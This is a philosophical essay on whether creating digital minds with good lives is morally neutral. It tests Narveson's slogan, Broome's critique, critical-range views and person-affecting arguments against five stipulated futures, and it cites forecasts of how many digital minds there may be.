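# Is creating happy digital minds morally neutral?

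## The question and five futures to test it on

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its standard examples concern human births, but the same questions arise for digital minds, meaning computer-based systems that are conscious and whose lives can go well or badly for them. In one possible future, Humans Only, the 10 billion people who already exist go on to live very good lives, and there are no digital minds. In another, Digital Added, those people live exactly the same lives, but a trillion digital minds also exist, each with a life as good as the humans'. Is Digital Added the better future?

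A common view about having children implies that creating a trillion good lives may not be good at all, even though it seems very good. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the view in a 1973 slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Pummer (2016), in *Adding Happy People*, distinguishes the question of whether adding happy people is good because of what they do for those who already exist from the question of whether it is good apart from that. Someone who accepts Narveson's slogan answers no only to the second question. They can still count the joy a child brings to its family and any harm the child does by using up resources, but not the goodness of the child's life for the child. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this view the intuition of neutrality and thinks it is the most common intuition on the subject. Broome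 shares the intuition but ends up rejecting it.

Narveson's argument came before the slogan. In *Utilitarianism and new generations* (1967), Narveson reasoned that any calculation of happiness presupposes people whose happiness is in question. A new person's future happiness is therefore not by itself a reason to produce them, although their future misery would be a reason not to. The paper's target was utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Narveson later said the main point of that first paper was that utilitarians are committed only to making people happy, not to making happy people.

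Broome argues that overcrowding does not explain the intuition. Each new person uses resources that others could have had, but so does each existing person. If the harm this does to others outweighed the good in an average new life, it would also outweigh the good in an average existing life, and we ought to be glad when people die early, which almost nobody believes. Scarcity also plays no part in the choice between Humans Only and Digital Added, since the humans live equally well in both.

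### Terms and assumptions

Welfare here is a number for how well a whole life goes for the one who lives it. Broome calls this "lifetime wellbeing" and leaves open whether it consists of pleasure, accomplishment or something else. A life is good if its welfare is above zero and bad if its welfare is below zero. The scale has to be the same for humans and digital minds, so that a life at 80 is exactly as good for a digital mind as for a human.

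On the total view, one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total welfare. Total utilitarians also hold that an act is permissible only if no available alternative would have produced more welfare.

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* defines a person-affecting view as one on which the moral weight of someone's welfare depends on their status in time or possibility: whether they exist now, will in fact exist, or will exist whatever anyone chooses. These views typically class some people as "extra" and hold that nobody has a duty to create extra people for the sake of the good lives they would have. Thornley finds that all existing views imply something close to Narveson's slogan. In this literature, "person" can cover anyone with welfare, including digital minds.

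Many who find the slogan attractive also accept the procreative asymmetry. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, states it in terms of reasons: if we expect a life to be so bad that it is not worth living, that is a strong reason not to create it, but expecting a life to be worth living is not in itself a moral reason to create it. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, states it in terms of requirements instead. These versions are not equivalent, since a person may have a reason to do something without having a duty to do it. "Neutral" has several meanings for much the same reason.

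The phrase "all else equal" sets aside everything except the new lives themselves. It means that creating the minds neither harms nor benefits existing people, breaks no promise and violates nobody's rights. Real decisions never meet these conditions, but philosophers assume them because otherwise it would be unclear whether a verdict was based on the new lives or on their side effects.

We also assume throughout that the digital minds are conscious and that their lives are as good or as bad as the numbers indicate. Someone who thinks no computer could be conscious can still ask what would follow if some were.

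### The five futures

Humans Only and Digital Added test neutrality in its simplest form. Three variations show what else a view about creating digital minds implies.

| Future | Existing humans | Digital minds | Total welfare (trillions) | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans Only | 10 billion at 80 | none | 0.8 | The baseline for the other four |
| Digital Added | 10 billion at 80 | 1 trillion at 80 | 80.8 | Whether new good lives add value when nobody else gains or loses |
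| Digital Better | 10 billion at 80 | the same 1 trillion at 90 | 90.8 | Whether someone neutral about creating the minds can still prefer that their lives go better |
| Digital at a Cost | 10 billion at 79 | the same 1 trillion at 90 | 90.79 | Whether new good lives can outweigh a small loss to existing people |
| Digital with Misery | 10 billion at 80 | the same 1 trillion at 80, plus 1 million at −50 | 80.79995 | Whether new good lives can make up for new bad ones |

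Digital Added contains 101 times as much welfare as Humans Only, and 99% of it belongs to the digital minds. Someone who is neutral between the two futures leaves that 99% out of the comparison. Pummer imagines a similar case without digital minds, in which pressing a button would create billions of happy people on lush, distant planets without making anyone else worse off, and believes it would be wrong not to press it. A defender of Narveson would see nothing wrong with leaving it unpressed.

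Digital Better contains the same digital minds as Digital Added, each ten points better off, and the humans are unaffected. Hardly anyone would deny that Digital Better is the better of the two. It is difficult to hold this view while also being neutral between Humans Only and each of these two futures.

In Digital at a Cost, each of the 10 billion humans has one point less than in Humans Only. That is a loss of 10 billion points, while the new minds add 90 trillion, 9,000 times as many. The total view therefore clearly favors Digital at a Cost, but someone who gives the new lives no weight would count only the loss to humans.

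Digital with Misery has one wretched digital mind for every million that thrive. On the total view, the wretched minds make little difference, because they subtract only 50 million points from more than 80 trillion. But the procreative asymmetry gives weight to bad new lives and none to good ones. Applied simply, life by life, it counts the million wretched lives as reasons against this future and finds no reason for it.

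### Why digital minds raise the stakes

Ordinary policy already relies heavily on neutrality, though this goes unnoticed. Safer roads save people who then have children, and those children have children of their own. The total welfare of these descendants will generally be much greater than that of the people saved, yet Broome points out that economists routinely leave it out when they value road safety. If neutrality is false, they have been leaving out most of the effect. Broome makes the same point about global warming, which will change the size of the future population in ways nobody has tried to value.

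With humans, these effects are mostly by-products, and they build up over generations. With digital minds, they could be faster and larger, and the makers would also have some control over how well the minds' lives go. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, start from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life, but noted that a large enough population gives a similar result, and that population size has no obvious limit. Shulman and Bostrom argue that population size is one of several ways in which digital minds could surpass humans. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare a "super-beneficiary".

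The simplest way to create many digital minds is to copy them. Software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, and people can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it. A few digital minds could become a vast population within a fraction of a human lifetime, while human population growth on that scale would take centuries. The same economics could drive the minds' wages down to the cost of running them and lead owners to delete older minds as soon as better ones are available, so a much larger population would not necessarily mean many more good lives. Shulman and Bostrom also note that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or the same person running twice, and the totals in the table depend on the trillion minds being separate individuals.

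Copying on this scale also needs a motive. In the research agenda *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin expect that a very rapid population explosion could follow if there are incentives to build conscious systems and nothing counteracts them. They regard it as highly uncertain whether such incentives will exist, because the designs that give rise to consciousness may have little commercial value.

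A second route is the low resource needs of digital minds. They do not need food or housing, and do not have to suffer from pollution, disease or ageing. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. They argue that under scarcity, this ratio would be a powerful argument for giving the energy to the digital minds.

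A digital mind could also get more life by running faster. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run thousands of times faster than people, perhaps millions. A mind at a thousand times human speed would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, and they think experienced time is the right measure of how much life it has had. Running a mind faster takes more hardware, at first roughly in proportion to the speed. Unlike copying, speeding up can give the extra life to a mind that already exists, so a person-affecting view that gives no weight to the ten-billionth copy may still give full weight to speeding up the first one.

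The last main route is to redesign pleasure and pain themselves. Human pleasures fade with repetition, and hunger or boredom limits them, because they evolved to keep our ancestors reproducing. Designers of digital minds could loosen those limits and allow intense pleasure that lasts. More speculatively, they could make pleasures stronger than any a human can feel. Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds in a fire, while no single meal or mating could gain it nearly as much. An engineer would not be under that pressure. Shulman and Bostrom also describe routes for theories of welfare that give less importance to pleasure, such as creating minds whose desires are very easy to satisfy.

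The five futures are modest by comparison. Their digital minds have welfare of 80 or 90, close to the human level, and nearly all of the effect comes from how many of them there are. Even so, the choice of moral view makes a large practical difference. Shulman and Bostrom observe that many people who think creating good lives is important would regard a failure to fill the future with super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of the future's potential value. A strict reading of Narveson's slogan implies that the same failure would breach no duty.

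### How many there might be

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people for forecasts in February and March 2025. Eighteen did research on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 7 were professional forecasters, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and 4 claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's.

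The median participant thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that somebody will eventually create one. The median probability that this happens before the end of 2025 was only 4.5%, but it rose to 20% for 2030 and doubled to 40% for 2040. For 2050 it was 50%, and for 2100 it was 65%.

Participants were then asked to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040, and to estimate how many years would pass before digital minds' combined welfare capacity matched that of a given number of humans. The median answers were 1 year for a thousand humans, 2 years for a million, 5 for a billion and 10 for a trillion. A minority expected much slower growth, which raised the mean for a trillion to about 498 years, even with answers of "never" excluded. As one participant pointed out in a written answer, the supposition also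 favours quick growth, because a world that produces a digital mind by 2040 is presumably one where they are fairly easy to make.

These figures concern the minds' capacity for welfare, or how much they could gain or suffer. The participants reached no consensus on how the minds' lives would actually go, and leaned only slightly towards the positive. Some expected developers to design for wellbeing, while others expected neglect, mistreatment or suffering during training. Most also doubted that minds with more than a thousand times the human capacity for welfare would contribute much within the first ten years, which makes them more sceptical about super-beneficiaries than Shulman and Bostrom, at least for the near term. Some questioned whether the welfare of such different beings can be compared or added up at all, but in the five futures this is possible by stipulation.

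Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. This seems to have had little effect on their estimates of when digital minds will arrive. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports a larger survey, of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, whose median estimates of the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 were 25–30%. That falls between Caviola and Saad's figures for 2030 and 2040. A survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers suggests more doubt among people who attend consciousness conferences. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), 39% of their 247 respondents included future AI systems among the groups with some conscious members, and 6% included current ones. But the question had no option for the undecided, so the other 61% were not all sceptics.

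*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2025) forecasts how many digital minds there will be. A system counts, whether or not it is conscious, if it appears to have enough of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the capacity to learn and change, and general intelligence. The forecast therefore covers AI systems that will look like candidates for moral concern, and the number of conscious ones could be much lower, or zero.

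In one of two methods, Shiller predicts when a workable product will appear for each possible use of such systems and how many people will adopt it. The uses include virtual friends, secretaries, robots, employees and characters in simulated worlds. The medians for all the uses add up to 1.34 billion digital minds in 2050. The means add up to 12.1 billion, which is higher because a few unlikely scenarios involve enormous numbers of simulated people or artificial office workers. The upper estimate, the sum of the 97.5th percentiles, is 91.3 billion. In the abstract, Shiller more cautiously estimates hundreds of millions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

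The other method starts from computing power. Shiller estimates how much the world's AI chips will provide, guesses what share will go to digital minds, and divides by what one mind needs. The result depends almost entirely on that last number. In one example, the chips of 2050 perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations a second and 0.1% of that goes to digital minds. If a mind needs 10¹⁸ operations for each second of experience, the chips can support 20,000 minds. If it needs 10¹⁵, a figure for the human brain that came up in Caviola and Saad's survey, they can support 20 million. When Shiller instead assumes a mind needs as much computing power as a small language model, with the same 0.1% share and rather optimistic growth in computing, the result for 2050 is about 284 billion.

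All of Shiller's totals for 2050 are below the trillion minds in the test futures. A trillion is nearly 750 times the sum of the medians. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, a trillion minds would need fifty times all the computing power in Shiller's illustration. Caviola and Saad's median answer reaches a trillion within ten years of the first digital mind. One argument for such answers is that better algorithms will keep reducing the computing a given task requires.

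## What "neutral" can mean, and the problem with each meaning

Someone who calls it neutral to create a digital mind with a good life might mean that the world would be equally good with or without the mind. They might instead mean that neither world is better, although the two are not equally good. Or they might mean only that, as a matter of duty, it is permissible either to create the mind or not to. Broome reads the intuition as a claim about goodness: a world with an extra person is neither better nor worse than an otherwise identical world without that person.

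### Equally good

Suppose that adding a good life leaves the world exactly as good as it was. Digital Added and Digital Better each add a trillion good lives to Humans Only and change nothing else, so each must be exactly as good as Humans Only. If two things are each exactly as good as a third, they are exactly as good as each other, so Digital Added and Digital Better must be equally good. But that is false, since every mind is better off in Digital Better and nobody is worse off.

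One way out is to deny that a future is better when the same people exist, some of them are better off and nobody is worse off. Followers of Narveson can hardly do that, since they are in favor of making people happy. The other is to deny that equal goodness is transitive, which means that if A is as good as B, and B is as good as C, then A is as good as C. Broome holds that transitivity belongs to the logic of comparative words such as "better". Cullity (2005) finds his case convincing in *Weighing Lives*, a review of Broome's book of the same name.

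The argument still allows one neutral level. If creating a mind at level 80 leaves the world exactly as good as before, creating one at 81 makes it better and creating one at 79 makes it worse. Broome adds that the neutral level might depend on context, such as how many people already exist and how well off they are. But the intuition was that creating good lives in general is neutral, and a single level includes almost none of them.

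On the simplest theory with a single neutral level, each life adds its welfare minus that level to the value of a future, so a life below the level subtracts value. A level of zero gives the total view. With a level of 85, Digital Added is 5 trillion points worse than Humans Only, and Digital Better is 5 trillion points better.

With a level as high as 85, a mind at −50 would count for −135 and a mind at 80 for −5, so it would be better to create a million wretched minds than 28 million thriving ones. Population ethicists call this the Sadistic Conclusion. A low level leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living are better than any number of wonderful ones. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral* (Bykvist 2007) argues that the Repugnant Conclusion is less bad than the Sadistic Conclusion and that the level should be zero.

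Broome prefers a neutral level above zero. In a life at zero throughout, continuing would at every moment be no better than ending, and Broome thinks such a life might be as bad as one spent entirely in a coma, which it would be better not to start. Bykvist replies that Broome cannot consistently say this. If the coma is bad for the person in it, the life is below zero and is not evidence about lives at zero. If it is not bad for them, it is hard to see how it makes the world worse on a theory where only welfare and its distribution matter.

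Creating a trillion minds at 80 will make the world much better or much worse unless the level is almost exactly 80.

### Neither better nor worse

Sometimes neither of two options is better than the other, yet they are not equally good. Broome's example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother, who needed him desperately, and leaving to fight for the Free French. The values involved are so different that it may be impossible to weigh them precisely. Philosophers call such options incomparable, or incommensurate.

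Qizilbash's *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality* gives a more everyday case. Given an excellent French meal and an excellent Italian meal, it may be that neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the French meal would have to make it better than the Italian one, but it need not. Some philosophers say that the two meals are "on a par", a relation they distinguish from both exact equality and incomparability.

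Humans Only can be like the Italian meal, Digital Added like the French meal, and Digital Better like the improved French meal. Digital Better is then better than Digital Added, but neither is better or worse than Humans Only. This is consistent because "neither better nor worse than" is not transitive, so the argument against equal goodness does not apply.

It also allows a neutral range, a span of welfare levels at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding a life below the range makes the world worse, and adding one above it makes the world better. The calculations below use a range from 0 to 100. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, finds strong reason to start the range at zero, because if it started higher, adding some lives that are good for those who live them would make the world worse. The upper limit of 100 is arbitrary, but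 it has to be above 90 for creating the minds in all the test futures to be neutral.

The standard way to turn a neutral range into a ranking is a critical-range view. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, describes it as follows. Pick a level *q* in the range, subtract it from each person's welfare, and add up the results:

value of a future at level *q* = sum over everyone in it of (welfare − *q*)

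The same calculation applies at every other level in the range. One future is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high at every level. If one future has a higher value at some levels and a lower value at others, the two are incomparable.

The difference in value between two futures changes steadily with *q*, so checking the two ends of the range is enough here. The table shows the change in value, in trillions, when each digital future replaces Humans Only.

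| Future | Change at *q* = 0 | Change at *q* = 100 | Compared with Humans Only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Added | +80 | −20 | Incomparable |
| Digital Better | +90 | −10 | Incomparable |
| Digital at a Cost | +89.99 | −10.01 | Incomparable |
| Digital with Misery | +79.99995 | −20.00015 | Incomparable |

When two futures contain the same number of people, *q* cancels out and the one with more total welfare is better. Digital Better is therefore 10 trillion points better than Digital Added, whatever the value of *q*.

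Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) point out in *The structure of critical sets* that published versions of this approach disagree about lives exactly at an endpoint of the range. If the range goes up to and includes 100, adding a mind at exactly 100 makes the world better on one version, while on another the worlds with and without that mind are incomparable. Minds at 80 and 90 are well inside the range, so the table is the same on both versions.

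A critical-range view is neutral about good lives without being a person-affecting view. Bossert and colleagues explain that such theories depend only on welfare levels, not on who has them. An existing human at 80 and a possible digital mind at 80 count the same way in the sum. The view is even neutral about the existing humans, since a world where nobody had ever lived would be incomparable with Humans Only. A person-affecting view would treat the 10 billion humans differently because they already exist.

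### How neutrality becomes greedy

Broome thinks incomparability gives the wrong result when new lives come with harm to existing people. In Digital at a Cost, every human loses a point of welfare and a trillion minds come into existence with welfare in the neutral range. The loss is bad and the new lives are neutral, so the combination should be bad, but incomparability implies that it isn't.

If adding the minds is neutral, Digital Added is not worse than Humans Only. Digital at a Cost is better than Digital Added, because the same individuals exist in both and the minds gain 10 trillion points while the humans lose 10 billion. If Digital at a Cost were worse than Humans Only, then by transitivity Digital Added would be too, which contradicts neutrality. So Digital at a Cost is not worse than Humans Only, even though it is worse for every human and the only other change, adding the minds,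 was supposed to be neutral.

Egalitarians might question the middle step, because everyone is at 80 in Digital Added but the two groups are unequal in Digital at a Cost. Broome designed his own example to appeal to egalitarians, and this one can be changed to do the same. If the minds start at 60 instead of 80 and everybody then moves to 79, each human loses one point, each mind gains 19, and the inequality disappears. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

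So far this shows only that Digital at a Cost is not worse than Humans Only. Rabinowicz uses a fourth option to show that a future of this kind is not better either. In this option, the humans are at 79 and there are no digital minds, which is plainly worse than Humans Only. If Digital at a Cost were better than Humans Only, it would also be better than this fourth option. But the only difference between Digital at a Cost and the fourth option is the added minds, and adding them is supposed to be neutral. Digital at a Cost and Humans Only must therefore be incomparable, as listed in the table.

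Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can prevent good or bad things that happen alongside the new lives from making the outcome better or worse overall. If the humans lost all 80 points each, the change from Humans Only would range from +89.2 trillion to −10.8 trillion, and the two futures would still be incomparable. They would be incomparable even if the humans fell to −100, so that every human life was terrible, because the change would range from +88.2 trillion to −11.8 trillion.

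Adding more lives can neutralize more harm because each life widens the gap between the totals at different levels. A new mind at 90 adds 90 points at *q* = 0 and subtracts 10 at *q* = 100. A trillion such minds can therefore neutralize any harm smaller than 90 trillion points, or 9,000 points for each of the 10 billion humans. Neutralizing the one-point loss in Digital at a Cost would take only about 111 million minds, less than a tenth of Shiller's median total for 2050.

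Rabinowicz admits that the step-by-step argument is weaker when the harms are large. In his example, two people lose most of their welfare while a hundred others gain a little each, and some people will doubt that this is an improvement, whatever the totals. A example with different numbers can answer that doubt. Suppose there are a hundred digital minds for every human, and the minds rise from 1 to 90 while the humans fall from 80 to 2. Each mind gains more than any human loses, and the lowest welfare level rises from 1 to 2. Anyone who accepts this as an improvement, and thinks that adding minds at 1 is neutral, has to accept that the final future is not worse than Humans Only, even though the humans lose nearly all their welfare.

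Benefits to humans can disappear in the same way. Suppose the trillion minds at 90 are such good doctors and scientists that every human rises from 80 to 100. The change in value then ranges from +90.2 trillion to −9.8 trillion, so this future is no better than Humans Only, even though every human is better off and every mind has a very good life.

Because of greediness, even the suffering of the new minds themselves can be neutralized. On a critical-range view, the million wretched lives in Digital with Misery make it worse than Digital Added, but not worse than Humans Only. Just over 625,000 minds at 80 would neutralize those lives. People who accept the procreative asymmetry presumably don't mean to allow this.

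Broome's main complaint is practical. If neutrality is greedy, we can no longer ignore population size when we judge a policy. Global warming will kill tens of millions of people, but because it will also affect population size, we would probably have to call it neutral instead of bad. The same would be true of almost any policy with lasting effects on population, including a change in taxes. Broome finds this absurd and concludes that adding a person is generally either good or bad.

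Broome considers softening that conclusion by counting future welfare for less the later it comes. Effects on the human population build up over centuries, so even a modest discount rate would make them small. He rejects this, partly because it would make the killing of thousands in Caesar's wars far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War. Discounting might also fail for digital minds, because they could multiply very quickly, and Broome notes that discounting would not help if the population changed unnaturally fast.

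### Is greediness a fault?

Rabinowicz thinks Broome has used "neutral" in two senses. In one, a neutral addition leaves the value of the world unchanged, so combining it with something bad should be bad overall. In the other, a neutral addition on its own makes the world neither better nor worse. The intuition was originally about this second sense, and it holds if the worlds with and without the extra minds are incomparable. Incomparable worlds are not equally good, so we have no reason to expect the addition to have no effect on the overall value when something else changes too.

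Qizilbash similarly separates a "core" intuition, that some range of welfare levels is neutral when nobody else is affected, from the demand that neutrality not be greedy. Broome states this demand explicitly in later work: if the added people are within the neutral range, a future that is worse for existing people must be worse overall, and one that is better for them must be better overall. Qizilbash reports that Frick calls this the non-greediness principle and gives reasons to reject it. Qizilbash also thinks defenders of the core intuition need not accept it.

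An example of Cullity's strengthens the case for rejecting it. It involves three possible digital minds and three futures, each containing two of the minds.

| Future | Mind 1 | Mind 2 | Mind 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 1 | does not exist |
| G | 1 | does not exist | 10 |
| H | does not exist | 10 | 1 |

If neutrality is not greedy, minds that exist in only one of two futures don't affect which future is better. Only Mind 1 exists in both F and G, and it is better off in F, so F is better than G. Only Mind 3 exists in both G and H, and it is better off in G, so G is better than H. Only Mind 2 exists in both H and F, and it is better off in H, so H is better than F. These rankings form a circle, which transitivity forbids. The argument doesn't depend on adding up welfare, so a different way of weighing gains and losses would not remove the problem.

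Broome, Rabinowicz and Frick can all agree that nothing satisfies both the core intuition and the ban on greediness, but they disagree about which of the two was the point of the intuition. I think Rabinowicz is right that incomparability is bound to absorb some gains and losses, as it does with the two meals. But there it absorbs only a slightly better sauce, while here it absorbs 9,000 points of welfare for every human alive. The more minds we create, the more harm their existence can neutralize, and the theory sets no limit on this.

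Qizilbash tentatively suggests a limit. On one of the two views he defends, parity is a form of rough equality, so significantly improving one of two options makes it better than the other. He has a "hunch" that adding people on these terms could not justify a significant sacrifice of other values, though he is unsure whether the view should cover cases where existing people lose anything. The example where the humans fall from 80 to 2 shows why such a limit is hard to keep. If adding minds at 1 is neutral and raising them to 90 at the humans' expense is an improvement, then transitivity alone implies that the sacrifice does not make things worse. Keeping the limit would therefore require rejecting one of those two assumptions.

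The rough-equality view has another difficulty with thriving digital minds. If Digital Added is roughly equal to Humans Only, and ten more points for each of a trillion minds is a significant improvement, then Digital Better is better than Humans Only. Broome objects that this makes the neutral range too narrow. Qizilbash answers that the range might still cover a wide variety of "merely satisfactory" lives, and that one could adjust the view to widen it further. But on the original version of his view, adding flourishing lives makes the world better, so adding a trillion flourishing minds would be very good, and Narveson's slogan would be false of them.

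Super-beneficiaries raise the same issue for any range with an upper limit. If the range is 0 to 100, a mind at 1,000 adds at least 900 points measured against any level in the range, so creating it makes the world better. A defender of neutrality can remove the upper limit, as some economists who work on these theories allow, but would then have to say that adding a life never makes the world better, however wonderful that life is.

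### What makes the futures incomparable?

Broome also suspects that incomparability is a "fudge" here. Sartre's student faced a clash between different values, but Digital Added seems to contain more of what Humans Only already contains, so it is unclear why the two should be so hard to compare.

Rabinowicz answers by defining "better" in terms of preference. One future is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and two are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Each level in the neutral range corresponds to a permissible way of ranking futures. One person might welcome new minds whose welfare exceeds 40, while another might want it to exceed 95. The first would prefer Digital at a Cost over Humans Only, the second would prefer Humans Only, and neither would be mistaken. Someone more cautious could decline to rank the two futures.

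Broome replies, in a passage that Qizilbash quotes, that opposite preferences are fine in matters of taste but implausible in moral ones. This seems a fair worry about a choice that could make every human worse off. But Rabinowicz has a good answer to the charge of greediness, because Broome's own theory has the same feature. Broome believes there is a single neutral level but thinks its location is vague. If it could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, then it is also vague whether Digital at a Cost is better or worse than Humans Only. Broome accepts this, and says he never meant his theory to capture neutrality. He also concedes that vagueness and incomparability make it equally hard to know what to choose.

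Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. The top of a neutral range is presumably vague, so it might be unclear whether a mind at 99 improves the world, but clear that it does not make the world worse. Broome held that this is impossible, because if it is unclear whether one thing is better than another, it must also be unclear whether the second is better than the first. Rabinowicz cites a counterexample from the philosopher Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good in every respect except that one has more rhetorical skill, and it is unclear whether rhetorical skill counts. Then it is unclear whether the more eloquent one is the better philosopher, but clear that the other one isn't. Broome came to recognize the strength of this reply.

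Thornley's objections are harder to answer. He takes Broome's worry about greediness further. Suppose we add 17 billion digital minds at welfare 1 to Humans Only, and their lives contain a little happiness and no suffering. The alternative is a future in which the same 10 billion people have lives at −80. At *q* = 100, the happy future has a value of −1,883 billion and the miserable one −1,800 billion. At *q* = 0, the happy future is far better. The two are therefore incomparable, even though everyone in the first is at least mildly content and everyone in the second is miserable. Thornley calls results of this kind Maximal Greediness. Moving the range up or down does not avoid the problem, because any range will include some lives that contain only happiness or some that contain only suffering.

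Another of his objections concerns the edges of the range. Suppose that digital minds experience only steady happiness and that each hour of it is worth one point. With a range of 0 to 100, a single mind with 101 hours of happiness is not worse than a trillion minds with 99 hours each, because at *q* = 100 the single mind has a value of +1 and the trillion minds have a value of −1 trillion. Adding more minds with 99 hours each would not change this result. It is hard to believe that two hours could make such a difference.

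Thornley also argues that critical-range views are wrong about where incomparability arises. On these views, futures with the same number of people can always be ranked, because *q* cancels out. But one turbulent life with great highs and lows may be neither better nor worse than one drab life of "Muzak and potatoes", even if ketchup is added to the potatoes. Thornley's explanation is that there is often no exact rate at which a good makes up for a bad. A child offered jelly for eating a hundred peas may find the deal neither worth taking nor worth refusing, and removing one pea need not change that.

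On this account, lives are incomparable because they mix good and bad, and futures are incomparable because they contain such lives. This is quite different from Narveson's idea that new lives count for nothing because they are new. The account also seems to offer little support for neutrality about creating a digital mind whose life would contain only good things.

### Permissible but not required

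Broome rejects neutrality as a claim about goodness, but suggests that the intuition may partly be about responsibility, and that this part may survive. If a couple could have a child whose life would be good enough to make the world better, they may still do nothing wrong by remaining childless.

There is some evidence for this in how people talk about having children. Qizilbash quotes Narveson's qualification of the famous slogan: "neutral as a public policy, regarding it as a matter for private decision". Bykvist makes a related point about a couple who must choose between extending the life of their existing child and having another baby. Nearly everyone thinks they should save the existing child. Bykvist attributes this partly to the existing child being worse off otherwise and partly to parents' special duties, and concludes that the intuition is more about duty than value.

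Both of Broome's arguments do not apply to a claim about duty, because such a claim does not rank the futures. We can say that choosing Humans Only is permissible, whether the alternative is Digital Added or Digital Better, without implying that any of these futures are equally good. Someone can even agree with the total view that Digital Added contains about 100 times as much value as Humans Only and still deny that anyone has to bring it about, as long as they reject the utilitarian principle that we must always do what is best.

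But this leaves open which future is better, and that can matter even to people with no duty to create anyone. Even if there is no duty to create digital minds, we still need to know whether their makers may take a point of welfare from every human to do it. If Digital at a Cost is enormously better than Humans Only, there is at least something to weigh against that loss, but there is nothing if the new lives add no value. The absence of a duty also leaves open whether to be glad if the minds came into existence by accident, and whether a future without them would be a catastrophe of the kind Shulman and Bostrom describe, since a great loss of value can occur without anyone having done wrong.

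The couple's freedom may also depend on facts specific to having a child. Raising a child takes over much of the parents' lives, and most people think the decision is theirs to make. Digital Added, by contrast, places no burden on existing people, by stipulation, and a decision to create a trillion minds would hardly be private. Broome extends the idea to public questions only tentatively, saying that we may have no responsibility toward population as such, and so may be entitled to ignore even very large effects on it.

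Even if we are entitled to do so, we would still want to know why a trillion good lives create no duty when a million bad ones plainly do. Frick answers that our reason to give someone a good life is conditional on their existing.

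## Why a good life might give no reason to create it

A simpler defence of neutrality than Frick's starts from the thought that morality is about people, so nothing can make the world better unless it makes things better for somebody. If we never create a particular digital mind, nobody misses out, so nothing seems to have gone worse.

### Better for whom?

This defence rests on the person-affecting restriction, which holds that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. In a paper collected by Roussos and Bowman (2021) in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert find the restriction intuitively compelling. They support it with the example of levelling down. Suppose half of humanity has a wellbeing level of 90 and half has 70, and a government brings the better-off half down to 70 without helping anyone else. People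 are now equal, but it is hard to believe that the world is better overall. The restriction explains this, because the change is better for nobody.

To get from there to neutrality, we also need the claim that existing can never be better for someone than never existing. The argument about the test futures then goes like this:

1. Digital Added is better than Humans Only only if it is better for someone.
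2. It is not better for any of the humans, who are at 80 in both.
3. It is not better for any of the digital minds, because existing cannot be better for someone than never existing.
4. So Digital Added is not better than Humans Only.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 3. If existing can be better for someone than never existing, Digital Added is better for a trillion minds and worse for no one. By the standard Pareto principle, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, so Digital Added would be the better future.

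Greaves and Cusbert quote Broome's argument for step 3. Suppose living is better for a woman than never having lived. Then if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her. But in that case "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". So living cannot be better for her than never having lived.

The argument assumes that if one world is better for someone than another, this would be true whichever of the two came about. It also assumes that nothing can be better for a person who does not exist.

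Greaves and Cusbert reply that these assumptions also rule out comparisons that both sides accept. Suppose we choose Humans Only, so that the trillion minds never exist. Both sides want to hold that Digital Better is better for each of those minds than Digital Added, since each would be at 90 instead of 80. But if nothing can be better for someone who does not exist, that claim is false. Broome could answer that it would have been true if we had built the minds. However, his argument depends on whether one outcome is better for someone staying the same across two worlds, and it is hard to see why it should then change in a third. If it stays the same in every world, Digital Better would not be better for the minds even if we had built them. The same reasoning applies to us, since each of us might never have been born, so nothing would ever be better for anyone than anything else.

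They think the mistaken assumption is the one about people who do not exist. Some statements about a person are true even of a world without that person. If Tom had never existed, he would not have seen Mary, and his neighbour's house would not have had him in it. "Worse for Tom" might work in the same way. They propose that when we say one world is better for Tom than another, we are comparing two ways his life could go. A father can truthfully say that beans are good for a daughter who will never eat one, because he means that her health would improve if she did. Never being born is one way things could have gone for Tom, and they see no obstacle in metaphysics or semantics to ranking this "null life" below a good one.

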